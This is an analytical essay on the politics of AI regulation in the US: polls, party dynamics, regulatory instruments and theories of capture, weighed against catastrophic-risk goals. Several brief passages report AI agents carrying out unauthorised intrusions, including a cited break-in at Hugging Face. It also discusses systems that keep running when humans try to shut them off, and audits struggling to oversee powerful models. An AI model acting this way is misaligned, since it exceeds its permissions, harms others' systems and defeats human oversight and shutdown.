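# Is AI regulation a natural fit for political coalitions that favour regulation, and does it address catastrophic risk?

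## The claim and the terms it rests on

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation is the set of rules that governments place on the people and companies who build, sell or use AI systems. These rules can cover software that turns down loan applicants, chatbots that talk with twelve-year-olds, or the electricity that data centres draw from the local grid. Part of the debate concerns catastrophic AI risk, which is the risk that AI causes mass death or an irreversible loss of human control, whether because people misuse it or because the systems act against human intent. Anyone who wants governments to reduce that risk has to judge where to find politicians willing to act on it.

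One such view comes from titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider AI catastrophe one of the world's most pressing problems. Around the beginning of 2025, titotal criticised the movement for hoping that careful wording could keep AI from becoming a partisan issue. Titotal argued that AI's boosters had already sided with the political right, so opposition would settle on the left, "a natural fit for anti-big business, pro-regulation ideas". If effective altruists did not accept this, some other left-wing movement against AI would probably emerge and overtake them.

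*The current AI strategic landscape*, a February 2025 post on the same forum, contained much the same forecast in a more worried tone. Its author, a veteran of campaigns for economic equality and lower emissions, saw the public and experts on one side and corporations and government on the other, as in the struggle over climate change. The author thought a left-right split looked almost inevitable and would mean "a lot of trouble".

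### How catastrophic risk became a public matter

At that time most people knew AI as a tool for research and making pictures. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, then began to solve long, multi-step problems on their own and to write their developers' internal code. It adds that some carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

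The heads of the companies had meanwhile been warning about their own products. Elon Musk of xAI spoke of "civilization destruction" in 2023, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in 2025 that he saw a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". titotal suspects that talk of extinction serves the companies as marketing. That may explain some of the talk, but a break-in at another company is unlikely to serve as marketing.

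By September 2026, 64% of Americans polled by AP and the research centre NORC thought AI was developing "too fast". We can't tell from that answer what they were afraid of, since a person could give it because they fear human extinction or because their nephew can't find his first job.

After the midterm elections of November 2026, the incoming House had at least 259 Democrats to 173 Republicans and the Senate had 56 to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Donald Trump, a Republican, was still in the White House. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Political scientists use the word salience for how much an issue matters to people when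 they vote or act, as distinct from what they think of it. AI was clearly salient in this election, but it is less clear whether catastrophic risk was. *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, children's safety and utility bills that voters connected with data centres.

### Four links

The forum post was a forecast about where opponents of AI would gather, joined to some advice for effective altruists. It contained no promise that the left's rules would prevent a catastrophe. For the forecast to be good news to someone who fears one, four separate things have to be true:

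1. People who favour government rules on business in general favour rules on AI more than other people do.
2. Their support extends to measures against catastrophic risk.
3. The parties and alliances they belong to pass such measures when they hold power.
4. The measures, once in force, reduce the risk.

A few terms make these easier to handle. A general regulatory stance is a person's or party's overall leaning for or against regulation, before anyone has named a particular measure. A regulation-minded coalition is a party or alliance whose members generally favour government rules on business; in the United States this mostly means Democrats, although some conservatives want rules for technology firms too. A common yardstick for the first link is the partisan gap, the difference in percentage points between two parties' supporters on the same survey question. (It is a rough yardstick, since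 party and regulatory stance overlap without being identical.)

The links need different kinds of evidence. Surveys are evidence of what people support, while roll-call votes and statutes are evidence of what coalitions do. The effect of the measures is harder to establish, because nobody can directly count the catastrophes they prevented. The chain is also weaker than it seems on a quick reading. If each link had an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, the probability that all four hold would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. The 80% is invented, but the calculation illustrates why a strong case for the first link alone settles little. Even if a link fails, good regulation could come about in another way. For example, a cross-party majority frightened by a cyberattack could pass a good law even if voters who favour regulation had no special interest in AI.

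The data-centre votes of November 2026 illustrate how support for regulating AI can fail to extend to catastrophic risk. Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, by Crowell & Moring's count. One of those voters might generally favour rules on business and have voted yes because her electricity bill had gone up. Her general stance would then have carried over to AI, as forecast, and her side would have won. But the company can still build in another county and train the same model there, with the same safety tests or with none, and she may never have thought about that.

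Restrictions on data centres could still affect catastrophic risk if they spread widely enough to slow the training of new models, and some of their backers want this. William Lawrence, a Democrat who won a House seat in Michigan, built his campaign on opposition to local data centres and also called for a pause in AI development. A count of ballot measures doesn't distinguish voters who want to slow AI from voters worried about their electricity bills.

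titotal is personally a case of the same break. In comments on the forum the physicist calls extinction risk "massively overblown", refuses to join any movement that is solely about it, and would gladly join one about the harms of AI that are visible now. Most of the physicist's acquaintances apparently think likewise, as do most people on left-wing social networks such as Bluesky. This is one person's impression of their surroundings and no substitute for a survey. Still, it comes from the author of the forecast, and it suggests that the movement which was to make its home on the left might have little interest in catastrophe once it got there.

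People who work on catastrophic risk have long feared that everyday concerns would push extinction risk out of legislation altogether. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes this fear and argues that everyday concerns may instead be what gets lawmakers to consider extinction risk. Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing coalitions for the advocacy group Humans First, says of people preoccupied with present troubles, "It doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet."

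Concerns about jobs and electricity may lead legislators to regulate catastrophic risk, but only if they also write provisions on it into the bill, and it would be easier to leave them out. According to AP's summary, the White House's legislative framework of March 2026 called on Congress to protect children, keep electricity costs from surging, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and educate Americans in the use of AI. Congress could do all five without addressing catastrophic risk. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thinks Democrats might do well to align their proposals with this list, if they can also convince their voters that it covers everything those voters worry about.

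### What "regulate AI" can mean

Someone who says "regulate AI" hasn't specified which harm to prevent or which instrument to use. The harms most often raised are discrimination, fraud, harm to children, job loss, misuse of AI to make or use weapons, and loss of control over AI systems. The table lists the main instruments beside these harms. The examples are proposals and local measures, mostly from Crowell & Moring, and the chip-export bill is from Lau and colleagues.

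| Instrument | What it involves | Harms it can address | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Companies must publish facts or report incidents | Fraud, environmental costs, loss of control | Sen. Maria Cantwell's framework: prompt reports of safety incidents, including loss of control over AI agents |
| Testing | Someone measures what a system does | Discrimination, harm to children, weapons misuse | Sen. Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act: a federal standards institute, NIST, leads the testing of models |
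| Audits | An outsider checks the developer's safety work | Whatever harms the audit standard covers | FRONTIER Act: independent audits of frontier developers |
| Licensing | No release without permission | Weapons misuse, loss of control | An AI agency that grants licences to large developers |
| Liability | Injured people can sue | Discrimination, fraud, harm to children, hacking | AI Agent Accountability Act: lawsuits over hacking by AI agents |
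| Bans and shutdown powers | The law forbids a kind of system, or lets an official stop one | Loss of control, weapons misuse | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act; AI Kill Switch Act |
| Limits on computing power or data centres | The law restricts chips, sites or electricity | Local costs, use by hostile states, loss of control if the limits are wide | Local ballot measures; AI OVERWATCH Act: no sales of the most advanced chips to China |

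Much of the confusion arises because most instruments can serve more than one purpose. A legislator who votes for "testing" may have in mind a hiring program that rejects women more often than men, or a frontier model that gives usable help with a pathogen. The two tests use almost entirely different methods, and a law that requires testing for hiring bias does nothing about the pathogen risk. Apart from a ban or a general slowdown, these instruments do little about job loss, because a safe, audited system can still replace a bookkeeper. Warner's answer to job loss is therefore a fund for retraining and tuition.

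Licensing applies before anyone is harmed, whereas liability applies afterwards. The prospect of damages still makes companies careful in advance, and liability works best where harms are frequent and the defendant can pay. But no company could pay the damages for mass death, and few people might be left to sue, so liability is weakest as a deterrent against the most serious harms. The two shutdown powers now before Congress also differ in timing. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", while the Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a system has caused certain catastrophic incidents.

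The effect of a ban depends heavily on how it defines what is banned. A bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, and Rep. Greg Casar, a Democrat, would bar the release of superintelligence, broadly AI that exceeds human intelligence, and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to accelerate AI research, to get into secured computer systems without authorisation, and to keep running when a human tries to shut it off. If a system had to meet every criterion, the ban might cover only systems nobody has built yet, but if one were enough, it could cover models already in use, because frontier models have recently got into other people's computers without authorisation.

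Audits face a problem at the fourth link, whether measures work. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful, because it becomes harder to understand why they behave as they do. A coalition could therefore pass exactly the law its experts asked for and still find that auditors could not understand the models well enough to oversee them.

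A frontier safety law puts duties on developers of frontier models to reduce catastrophic risk. Hard governance means binding rules with enforcement, while soft governance means notices, guidance and voluntary standards. The accord that Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed in September 2026 is soft governance because it is voluntary. Preemption occurs when a federal law or order overrides or blocks state laws on the same matter, so a new federal law can leave people less protected than before if it displaces stricter state rules.

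### A regulatory stance is not the same as left-wing politics

The phrase "anti-big business, pro-regulation" combines two attitudes that people often don't hold together. Mehlman and Perault (2024), in *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington*, argued that AI had split the field into regulation optimists, who trust government to manage the risks, and regulation skeptics, who expect new rules to stifle innovation and protect established firms. Their strongest example is a British parliamentary report on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. To support a warning about regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulator, the report cited both the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the Open Markets Institute, a centre of the movement to break up large companies. The institute distrusted the rules because it opposes corporate power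 and feared that big companies would shape them.

The same essay has examples from Congress. The Democratic senator Michael Bennet proposed a federal agency for AI, an idea similar to ones that the chief executive of OpenAI and the president of Microsoft had floated. Opponents of a new agency included Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. These pairings date from 2024, and according to the essay it was not yet clear whether the new alliances would hold. Some mixing across party lines has continued. Josh Hawley, a Republican, is co-sponsoring the AI Agent Accountability Act with Chris Murphy, a Democrat, and the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House has two Democratic chairs and one Republican.

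People on the left can also be indifferent to catastrophic risk because they believe language models merely string together plausible words, a reason unrelated to their views on regulation. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* traces this belief through several left-wing publications. The writer Cory Doctorow calls AI a "spicy autocomplete machine", and an article in *The Nation* compares what it knows to what a calculator knows about sums. Someone who believes this can want strict rules on AI to protect artists, tenants or job applicants, but will see no point in a law against losing control of AI. People can keep such a belief for quite a while, particularly when their friends share it, even though it has become hard to reconcile with models that hack into companies unaided.

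Obernolte's record shows that a politician's general stance on regulation can be a poor predictor of the particular measures they support. In 2024 he argued for giving resources to existing agencies instead of creating a new one. In June 2026 he introduced the FRONTIER Act, which provides for audits and emergency orders. According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, by the end of November the Democrat Lori Trahan was rewriting the bill to preempt only weaker state laws and to require audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and she was considering going ahead without him.

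## Theories of which parties take up a new risk

titotal's forecast is partly about what political scientists call issue ownership, the public's habit of trusting one party more than another on a given issue. Petrocik (1996), in *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study*, explained how this habit could decide elections. Candidates talk about the issues on which voters already prefer their party. The more they talk about an issue, the more it weighs with voters, who then choose the party with the better reputation for handling it. Petrocik checked this against the presidential elections from 1960 to 1992, using news reports and voters' own accounts of the country's main problems. The candidates did stress different problems, and knowing what worried a voter helped to predict the vote even after Petrocik had allowed for the standard predictors.

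If AI worked this way, Democrats known for restraining companies would gain by talking about AI, and their reputation on it would grow. But they first need some reputation on AI, and so far neither party has much. YouGov's *Party Handling of Issues* (2026), a June survey of American adults, covered 28 issues. On handling AI, the parties tied at 17%. Another 32% thought both were about the same and 34% weren't sure, and no other issue had a higher figure for either answer. On the environment, Democrats led by 46% to 21%.

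Other polls from before the midterms look similar. Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026), in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. An April poll by Fox News (2026) had Democrats ahead by 51% to 46%, within the margin of error. Nearly everyone in that poll named a party, so perhaps a slight Democratic lean appears when people have to choose. The autumn campaign may have changed this.

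Catastrophic risk may also be a hard issue for any party to own. Petrocik et al. (2003), in *Issue Ownership and Presidential Campaigning, 1952-2000*, noted that no party automatically owns performance issues, such as the state of the economy or the country's security. Which party gets credit or blame depends on events. Preventing an AI disaster looks like a performance issue. If a disaster happened under one party's president, the other party could blame that president, but until then voters would have little to judge by.

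Under issue ownership, parties would also favour rules on whatever voters already worry about. Transformer cites a 2025 poll by Seismic in which existential risk came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. A party that followed its voters would therefore address other AI concerns first.

### Do voters follow their leaders?

A party cue is a signal from a party or its leaders about the party's position, which supporters can then adopt. A voter who has never thought about model audits can come to support them after learning that her senator does. If opinion on AI forms this way, the present tie between the parties could break quickly.

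Some evidence fits the theory that people follow their party's leaders. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, after the White House had changed hands. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that supporters of the German Greens and the American Democrats were more likely than other parties' supporters to favour four kinds of moderation of AI systems, including measures for safety and against bias. The paper suggests that these supporters were following their leaders. That may be right, but a survey taken at one time can't distinguish people who follow a party from people who chose it because they already agreed.

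Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 18*, contrasts two accounts by political scientists of how the parties came to divide over race. In Carmines and Stimson's *Issue Evolution* (1989), party leaders took up positions on race after 1964 and voters followed. Saunders and Alan Abramowitz have argued since 1998 that voters contributed at least as much to the division, by moving to the party that matched their views once its leaders had made their own views clear. If voters follow leaders, a few politicians could make AI safety the cause of either party, or of both. If voters sort themselves, the parties' positions on AI will depend on people's existing views on technology, jobs and regulation, and effective altruists' careful wording will matter as little as titotal expects.

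There is a little evidence for sorting. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that Republican local officials were already less supportive of AI regulation than Democratic ones in 2022 and 2023, when the national parties had hardly settled on positions. However, officials may take cues earlier than ordinary voters do.

### Distrust of large companies

titotal's other ground for the forecast was hostility to big business. If that hostility drives support for AI rules, people who distrust technology firms should want the rules more than people who trust them. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found no significant link of this kind, and political ideology made no difference either. Support was higher among people who saw AI as a high risk and among those who knew more about it.

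This counts against the forecast, but perhaps less than it seems. Support was strong in all seven countries, so there was less disagreement to explain. The analysis also estimated the effects of distrust and perceived risk together. If distrusting a company leads someone to see its products as dangerous, that effect of distrust would be counted as an effect of perceived risk.

An American poll suggests that voters' general stance on regulation carries over only partly to AI. In *National AI Toplines* (2025), a poll of 2,257 likely voters for the advocacy group Demand Progress, Democrats and Republicans differed by up to 40 percentage points when asked what worried them more about government regulation of business. They differed by at most 9 points on a similar question about regulating AI.

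A party may also lose votes by being hostile to technology companies. Dave Vorland, a defence official under Biden, argues this in *Democrats' Techlash Trap*, a report for Chamber of Progress, a centre-left coalition with corporate partners in the tech industry. As Saunders summarises it, Democrats spent four years attacking companies that people like, and lost working-class voters and young men. Vorland cites a poll in which seven of the largest technology companies had an average net favourability (favourable minus unfavourable opinions) of +34, while "Big Tech" as a category had −2. In another poll, 87% of voters wanted the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency, to work on data security, but only 29% wanted it to sue Meta over Instagram and WhatsApp.

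Saunders warns that Vorland's argument suits his funders and that the second poll was commissioned partisan research. Vorland's evidence is also limited because it concerns mergers, advertising and cryptocurrency rather than AI. If anything, the 87% is encouraging for safety rules, since these voters apparently wanted protection from products more than the breakup of companies. Democrats won in November 2026 after a campaign full of complaints about AI, but that election is a poor test of the "trap" because 42% of voters had told Daniller and colleagues in July that they saw their vote as a vote against Trump.

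### What unions and environmental groups want

Organised groups have more definite interests than voters. One reply to titotal on the forum proposed organised labour, "whether left or right", as the better ally. People who lose work to AI will look to the labour movement, which has far more members than any group that campaigns for a pause. Some of this alliance already exists. In *The Critics are Right*, Bracy describes a California coalition, led by her organisation TechEquity, that has made progress on AI rules in the state. It includes more than 40 left-leaning groups, from labour and civil rights to privacy.

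Unions may support AI regulation without asking for rules that address catastrophic risk. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* observed in 1983 that labour and industry both want regulators to protect them from competition, technological change and losses that threaten jobs and profits. A nurses' union might fight hard for a law that requires a human to check every scan an AI system reads, but it would have no particular reason to fight for tests of whether a frontier model can help someone make a pathogen. Environmental groups likewise have good reason to oppose a data centre's gas turbines or water use, which have little to do with the models it runs. Such groups could still support catastrophic-risk provisions in exchange for help with their own, but somebody would have to negotiate that.

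### Money, doubt and competition for attention

Both parties also raise money from people who don't want AI regulation. Saunders reports that Musk spent $300 million supporting Trump in 2024 and that Kamala Harris also raised significant sums from the industry. Transformer reports that Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections) backed by AI executives and investors, claims to have raised $140 million.

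Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, doubts that this money will buy as much as its donors hope. Fairshake, a similar political committee for the cryptocurrency industry, succeeded because few politicians cared strongly about crypto and few voters rewarded them for resisting. On AI, a candidate can win votes by opposing the industry, and can boast of being its target. This seems right for jobs and electricity bills, but it is less reassuring about catastrophic risk. If donors do best on matters that voters don't follow, they could lose the public fight over data centres and still get a clause on model audits removed from a bill in committee.

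Bracy, who is on the left herself, finds doubt about AI's power widespread among her colleagues. She regards it as a political liability the left has created for itself, whether or not the doubt is justified, because nobody can build a movement around a technology they have called unimportant. She also thinks the left talks about "algorithmic bias" while the right talks about people's children, their relationships and their sense of self. By her account, the technology journalist Brian Merchant makes a strong case that the left already owns the issue. She grants that the left isn't losing as badly as its critics think, but attributes much of the public support to the industry's bad conduct. If "own" has Petrocik's meaning, the tie in YouGov's survey supports Bracy's view over Merchant's.

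Her claim that the truth about AI's power doesn't matter politically holds for laws that protect workers, but not for laws to prevent loss of control, because people who doubt that AI is powerful see no need for them.

Even people who take AI seriously can disagree about which harms come first. Another reply to titotal described left-wing hostility to AI as "mostly orthogonal" to catastrophic risk, meaning it neither helps nor hurts. The hostility came from objections to AI art, dislike of tech billionaires and concern about biased algorithms. The writer still thought a coalition was possible, and suspected that it had failed to form mainly because activists treat public attention as fixed and so assume that discussing extinction takes attention away from discrimination.

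Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, described the resulting feud between "ethicists" and "doomers". Ethicists dismissed talk of extinction as hype or as a trick to distract from present harms, doomers dismissed present harms as trivial, and industry lobbyists gained from both. They proposed measures that each camp could support for its own reasons: more expertise in government, better methods of measuring AI systems, outside audits, public tracking of incidents, disclosure, and clear liability.

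Audits, incident reports and liability, all on Arnold and Toner's list, were in bills before Congress by late 2026. But the camps' agreement is partly verbal, because someone eventually has to decide what the auditors look for. Leicht shares the worry that extinction risk would drop out of a broad movement, or "omnicause". Arnold and Toner's approach avoids this only if the camps first agree on what the audits cover.

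### What allies ask in return

The writer who recommended organised labour in a forum reply also suggested how to win its support. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, could lobby for a stronger federal labour board and against *Janus*, the Supreme Court ruling that lets public employees decline to pay union fees. The writer admitted that people would see this as highly political. A Republican senator worried about superintelligence would then find that the leading advocates for addressing it also want stronger unions.

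*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* argues against bargains of this sort, and against gratuitous opinions generally. It begins with an astronomer who discovers an asteroid that may hit the Earth but posts about zoning reform between television appearances, which would make people start to wonder how real the asteroid was. The essay acknowledges that AI safety is political, since limits on computing power, licences and treaties all need governments. It recommends that advocates drop all other causes, make no endorsements except perhaps on AI safety, and cultivate champions in both parties.

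The essay's main evidence is climate change, which became a left-wing cause despite appeals on behalf of everyone's children. It gives three reasons: industries spent decades and billions labelling the cause left-wing, the solutions resembled what the left already wanted, and activists took up every other cause as well. A movement can control only the last of these. Even a perfectly disciplined campaign would have faced the oil companies and had to ask for regulation. The essay's advice may be sound, since unnecessary enemies are rarely useful, but it may do less to prevent a party split than its author hopes.

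A commenter on the essay objected that people who feared AI had already done harm by staying away from the left. The commenter argued that, without the left's suspicion of commercial motives, these people joined the companies building AI and helped them race. The author replied that much of the left thinks AI is a scam, and pointed to Republicans who are worried about AI, such as Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis.

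### An appeal to conservatives

Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor and a conservative, has tried to reach such Republicans. In a 2025 speech to the National Conservatism conference, he said superintelligence would ruin five things his audience cared about: survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He spent little time on survival, because people often seem unconcerned when he talks about extinction. Instead he described a future in which humanity survives, with children who have no jobs to grow into and young people who prefer an artificial partner to a spouse. He ended by calling for a worldwide halt to superintelligence development, enforced by treaties.

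That is about as strict as regulation gets, yet the audience could agree with the speech without liking regulation in general. Miller reported good questions and interest from conservative media, which is encouraging but weak evidence. There is some support from the other side too, as Bracy says the most compelling argument she has heard for regulating AI came from Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist.

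Leicht is sceptical of relying on the populist right. Senators risk little by proposing strict AI bills that are unlikely to pass, and he suspects that their interest in frontier safety is incidental and might not last if they gained power. He would rather see safety advocates work with the "tech right", the investors and executives close to Trump, on a deal that combines federal preemption with rules on frontier safety. His warning also applies to the left, since a Democrat who took up catastrophic risk while in opposition could lose interest once in charge of an economy that depends on AI investment.

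### Who shapes the rules

If a party takes up AI safety and begins to write rules, the industry may shape them to its own advantage. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the classic statement of regulatory capture, Stigler argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and have it designed mainly for their own benefit. A few firms have a great deal at stake in a rule and can organise easily, whereas each voter has little at stake and hardly any reason to study it. The firms can therefore offer politicians money and support that the public won't match. In return, they usually want the state to keep newcomers out rather than give them cash, because newcomers would claim a share of the cash. Stigler's examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

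For AI, Stigler's theory predicts licences that new companies struggle to get, paperwork that only a large developer can afford, and exemptions for models already on sale. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that any exemption for existing firms raises the relative costs of new ones. But they also list serious problems with the theory. Governments imposed many environmental and consumer rules that industry fought, and in the late 1970s the United States began to deregulate airlines and trucking, both of which Stigler had used as examples. Stigler also tended to assume that whatever helped an industry must hurt the public.

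Sam Peltzman, another economist in this tradition, allowed that regulation can both protect the public and benefit established companies. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives his example of drug approval, where trials may protect patients while their cost favours large, established companies. This milder version of the theory seems more useful for AI. Audits of frontier developers could reduce catastrophic risk and also make it harder for new companies to become frontier developers. That trade might be acceptable to people who fear extinction but not to opponents of monopoly. The money now going into campaigns against AI rules suggests that much of the industry expects the rules to hurt it.

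Yandle's theory explains why a rule can have both moral and self-interested supporters. Baptists want the law to close bars on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers want the same law because they profit when their competitors close. The Baptists give politicians a public reason to vote for it. A law that also put the bootleggers out of business would please the Baptists more, but it would lose the bootleggers' support.

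The content of AI rules would then depend on where moral and commercial interests overlap. Safety campaigners and a leading developer might both support licensing but disagree about a pause. Campaigners against discrimination and a firm that sells bias audits might both want those audits made compulsory. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a review by an economist who served in several administrations, found that which moral argument works can vary greatly from one administration to the next. A selfish supporter doesn't make a rule useless, since Sunday closing laws shut the bars whatever the bootleggers' motives. But neither theory gives any reason to think that the rule with the most backers will reduce catastrophic risk the most.

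### An invented vote

An invented example shows what can happen when one party adopts the cause. A chamber of 100 has 60 regulation-minded members and 40 others. Before either side claims the issue, 40% of the first group and 25% of the second support a bill on catastrophic risk. The regulation-minded party then adopts the bill, and support rises to 90% in the first group and falls to 5% in the second. A later election reverses the seats, leaving 40 regulation-minded members and 60 others. The last two rows of the table assume instead that 65% of each group supports the bill.

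| Situation | Votes from regulation-minded members | Votes from others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–40, no party has adopted the bill | 24 | 10 | 34 |
| 60–40, one party has adopted it | 54 | 2 | 56 |
| 40–60, the same party has adopted it | 36 | 3 | 39 |
| 60–40, 65% support in both groups | 39 | 26 | 65 |
| 40–60, 65% support in both groups | 26 | 39 | 65 |

When a party adopts the issue, a bill that had no chance of passing gains a majority, though 56 votes are not enough if the chamber requires 60. The incoming Senate is in much the same position, because it has 56 Democrats and most bills there need 60 votes to end debate. Trump can also veto any bill that passes.

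Cross-party support gives the best result in the table, but to get it advocates would have to raise support from 40% and 25% to 65% without either party's help. If they stay neutral and fail, they are left with 34 votes.

Most of the damage from adoption comes from the other party's reaction. If support among the other members had stayed at 25% after the bill became a party cause, the bill would have won a majority both before the seats reversed (64 votes) and afterwards (51). On these numbers, advocates can have one party as their champion if they keep 15% of the other members, because the bill needs only 6 of those 40 to reach 60 votes in the original chamber. They need 25% to keep a majority after that party loses an election.

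## What opinion surveys show about voters

American polls on AI usually find that most supporters of both parties favour regulation, with a larger majority among Democrats. This gives titotal's forecast some support. The partisan gap ranges from almost nothing to more than 30 percentage points, depending on the question asked.

Polls differ on how far apart Democrats and Republicans are about the speed of AI development. In a poll from around the start of June 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll from September in which 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. The gap is 5 points in the first poll and 22 in the second, though both seem to have asked the same question. Some Republicans may have changed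 their minds over the summer, since Trump has argued against slowing AI down. But the two pollsters also recruit respondents differently, so these polls alone can't show how much of the difference is a real change in opinion.

The gap between the parties varies as widely on questions about regulation. The parties were 6 points apart when the Program for Public Consultation (2026), at the University of Maryland, asked about a new federal agency for AI, and 24 points apart when the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked whether the government had done too little. Two polls from October 2026 fall in between: *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the progressive polling project Navigator Research, and a survey of Georgia's likely voters for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). The table also includes a May poll by Fox News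 (2026), an April 2023 Fox News poll for comparison, and an April 2025 poll by the University of Massachusetts Amherst.

| Poll | Sample | Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, April 2023 | 1,004 registered voters | Federal regulation of AI is very or somewhat important | 82% | 71% | 11 |
| UMass Amherst, April 2025 | National | Supports strict regulation of AI | 66% | 54% | 12 |
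| Program for Public Consultation, February 2026 (released in July) | 2,509 adults | Favours a new federal agency to monitor AI and enforce rules | 85% | 79% | 6 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 1,330 adult citizens | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Fox News, May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | Rules should put the public interest before innovation | 83% | 77% | 6 |
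| YouGov, May–June 2026 | US adults | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | US adults | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | National | Wants more regulation of AI | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, October 2026 | 1,000 likely voters in Georgia | Government should do more to regulate AI, rather than companies regulating themselves | 82% | 61% | 21 |
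| Same poll | Same | Opposes building more data centres for AI | 79% | 47% | 32 |

The partisan gap on regulation questions tends to be wide when the pro-regulation answer requires Republicans to criticise a Republican government. Telling Annenberg that the government has done too little means criticising the Trump administration, but people can favour a new agency without blaming those in charge.

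Other evidence also suggests that people answer such questions with the current president in mind. In the 2023 Fox poll, under Biden, 50% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans had at least some confidence that the government could regulate AI properly. In March 2025, under Trump, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, and fewer Democrats did, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). Democrats were still the more sceptical party in 2026, according to University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact*. Although the two parties seem to have more or less swapped places, the public as a whole hardly moved. In 2023, 59% of voters lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, and in 2026 Fox News put the figure at 63%.

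The 12-point gap in the UMass Amherst survey was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for respondents' other characteristics. Perhaps Democrats differ from Republicans in other ways that make people want strict rules, and party membership itself adds little. The unadjusted gap is still more useful to someone looking for allies, because it reflects the people who are actually in each party.

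### Why the figures are not a trend

The question, the pollster and the kind of respondent change from one row of the table to the next, so the table doesn't show that the parties drifted apart in the autumn of 2026. Likely voters in Georgia are a different population from American adults, and supporting "more regulation" is different from supporting a new agency.

Gaps between parties are also subject to sampling error. Pollsters usually publish a margin of error of about 3 points for the whole sample, but the margin on a gap between two parts of the sample is larger. Suppose that 430 of the 1,002 voters in Fox's May poll were Democrats and another 430 were Republicans. The standard error of the gap would be √(0.83 × 0.17/430 + 0.77 × 0.23/430), or about 2.7 points, which makes the margin of error a little over 5. The true gap could then be from about 1 point to about 11. In a poll this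 size, a gap of 6 is therefore hard to tell from a gap of 11, but fairly easy to tell from a gap of 24.

Navigator put the same question to the same kind of sample in December 2025 and October 2026, and the share of Americans who wanted more regulation rose by 6 points to 66%. Only 12% wanted less.

Pew's longer series of surveys is evidence against the idea that people on the left are naturally more worried about AI. From 2021 until recently, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. The share of Democrats who said so rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in June 2025, while the share of Republicans fell from about 59% in 2023 to 50%.

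In the same year, a Fox poll found that Democrats were 11 points more likely than Republicans to say federal regulation of AI was important. Republicans were apparently more worried about AI but less eager for rules. This is some of the better evidence that people's general views on regulation affect what they want done about AI, whatever their level of worry. But the comparison relies on two pollsters with different samples, so it is weak evidence by itself.

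### How wording and briefings raise agreement

The Program for Public Consultation explains a proposal to respondents and gives them the arguments for and against it before asking for their view. Overall, 80% of its respondents favoured the new agency. Support was much lower in an ordinary poll that YouGov conducted in July 2023 for a think tank that favours caution about AI. In that poll, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), 56% of voters supported a federal agency for AI and 14% opposed it.

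The 56% and 80% results may be closer than they look. In the 2023 poll, 30% of voters took neither side, and support among the rest was 56 out of 70, or 80%. If a briefing only led undecided people to pick a side, and they split as everyone else had, support would rise from 56% to 80% without anyone switching sides. The arguments may also have persuaded people, or opinion may have moved in the three years between the surveys. To separate these explanations, a pollster would have to compare the same people's answers before and after the briefing.

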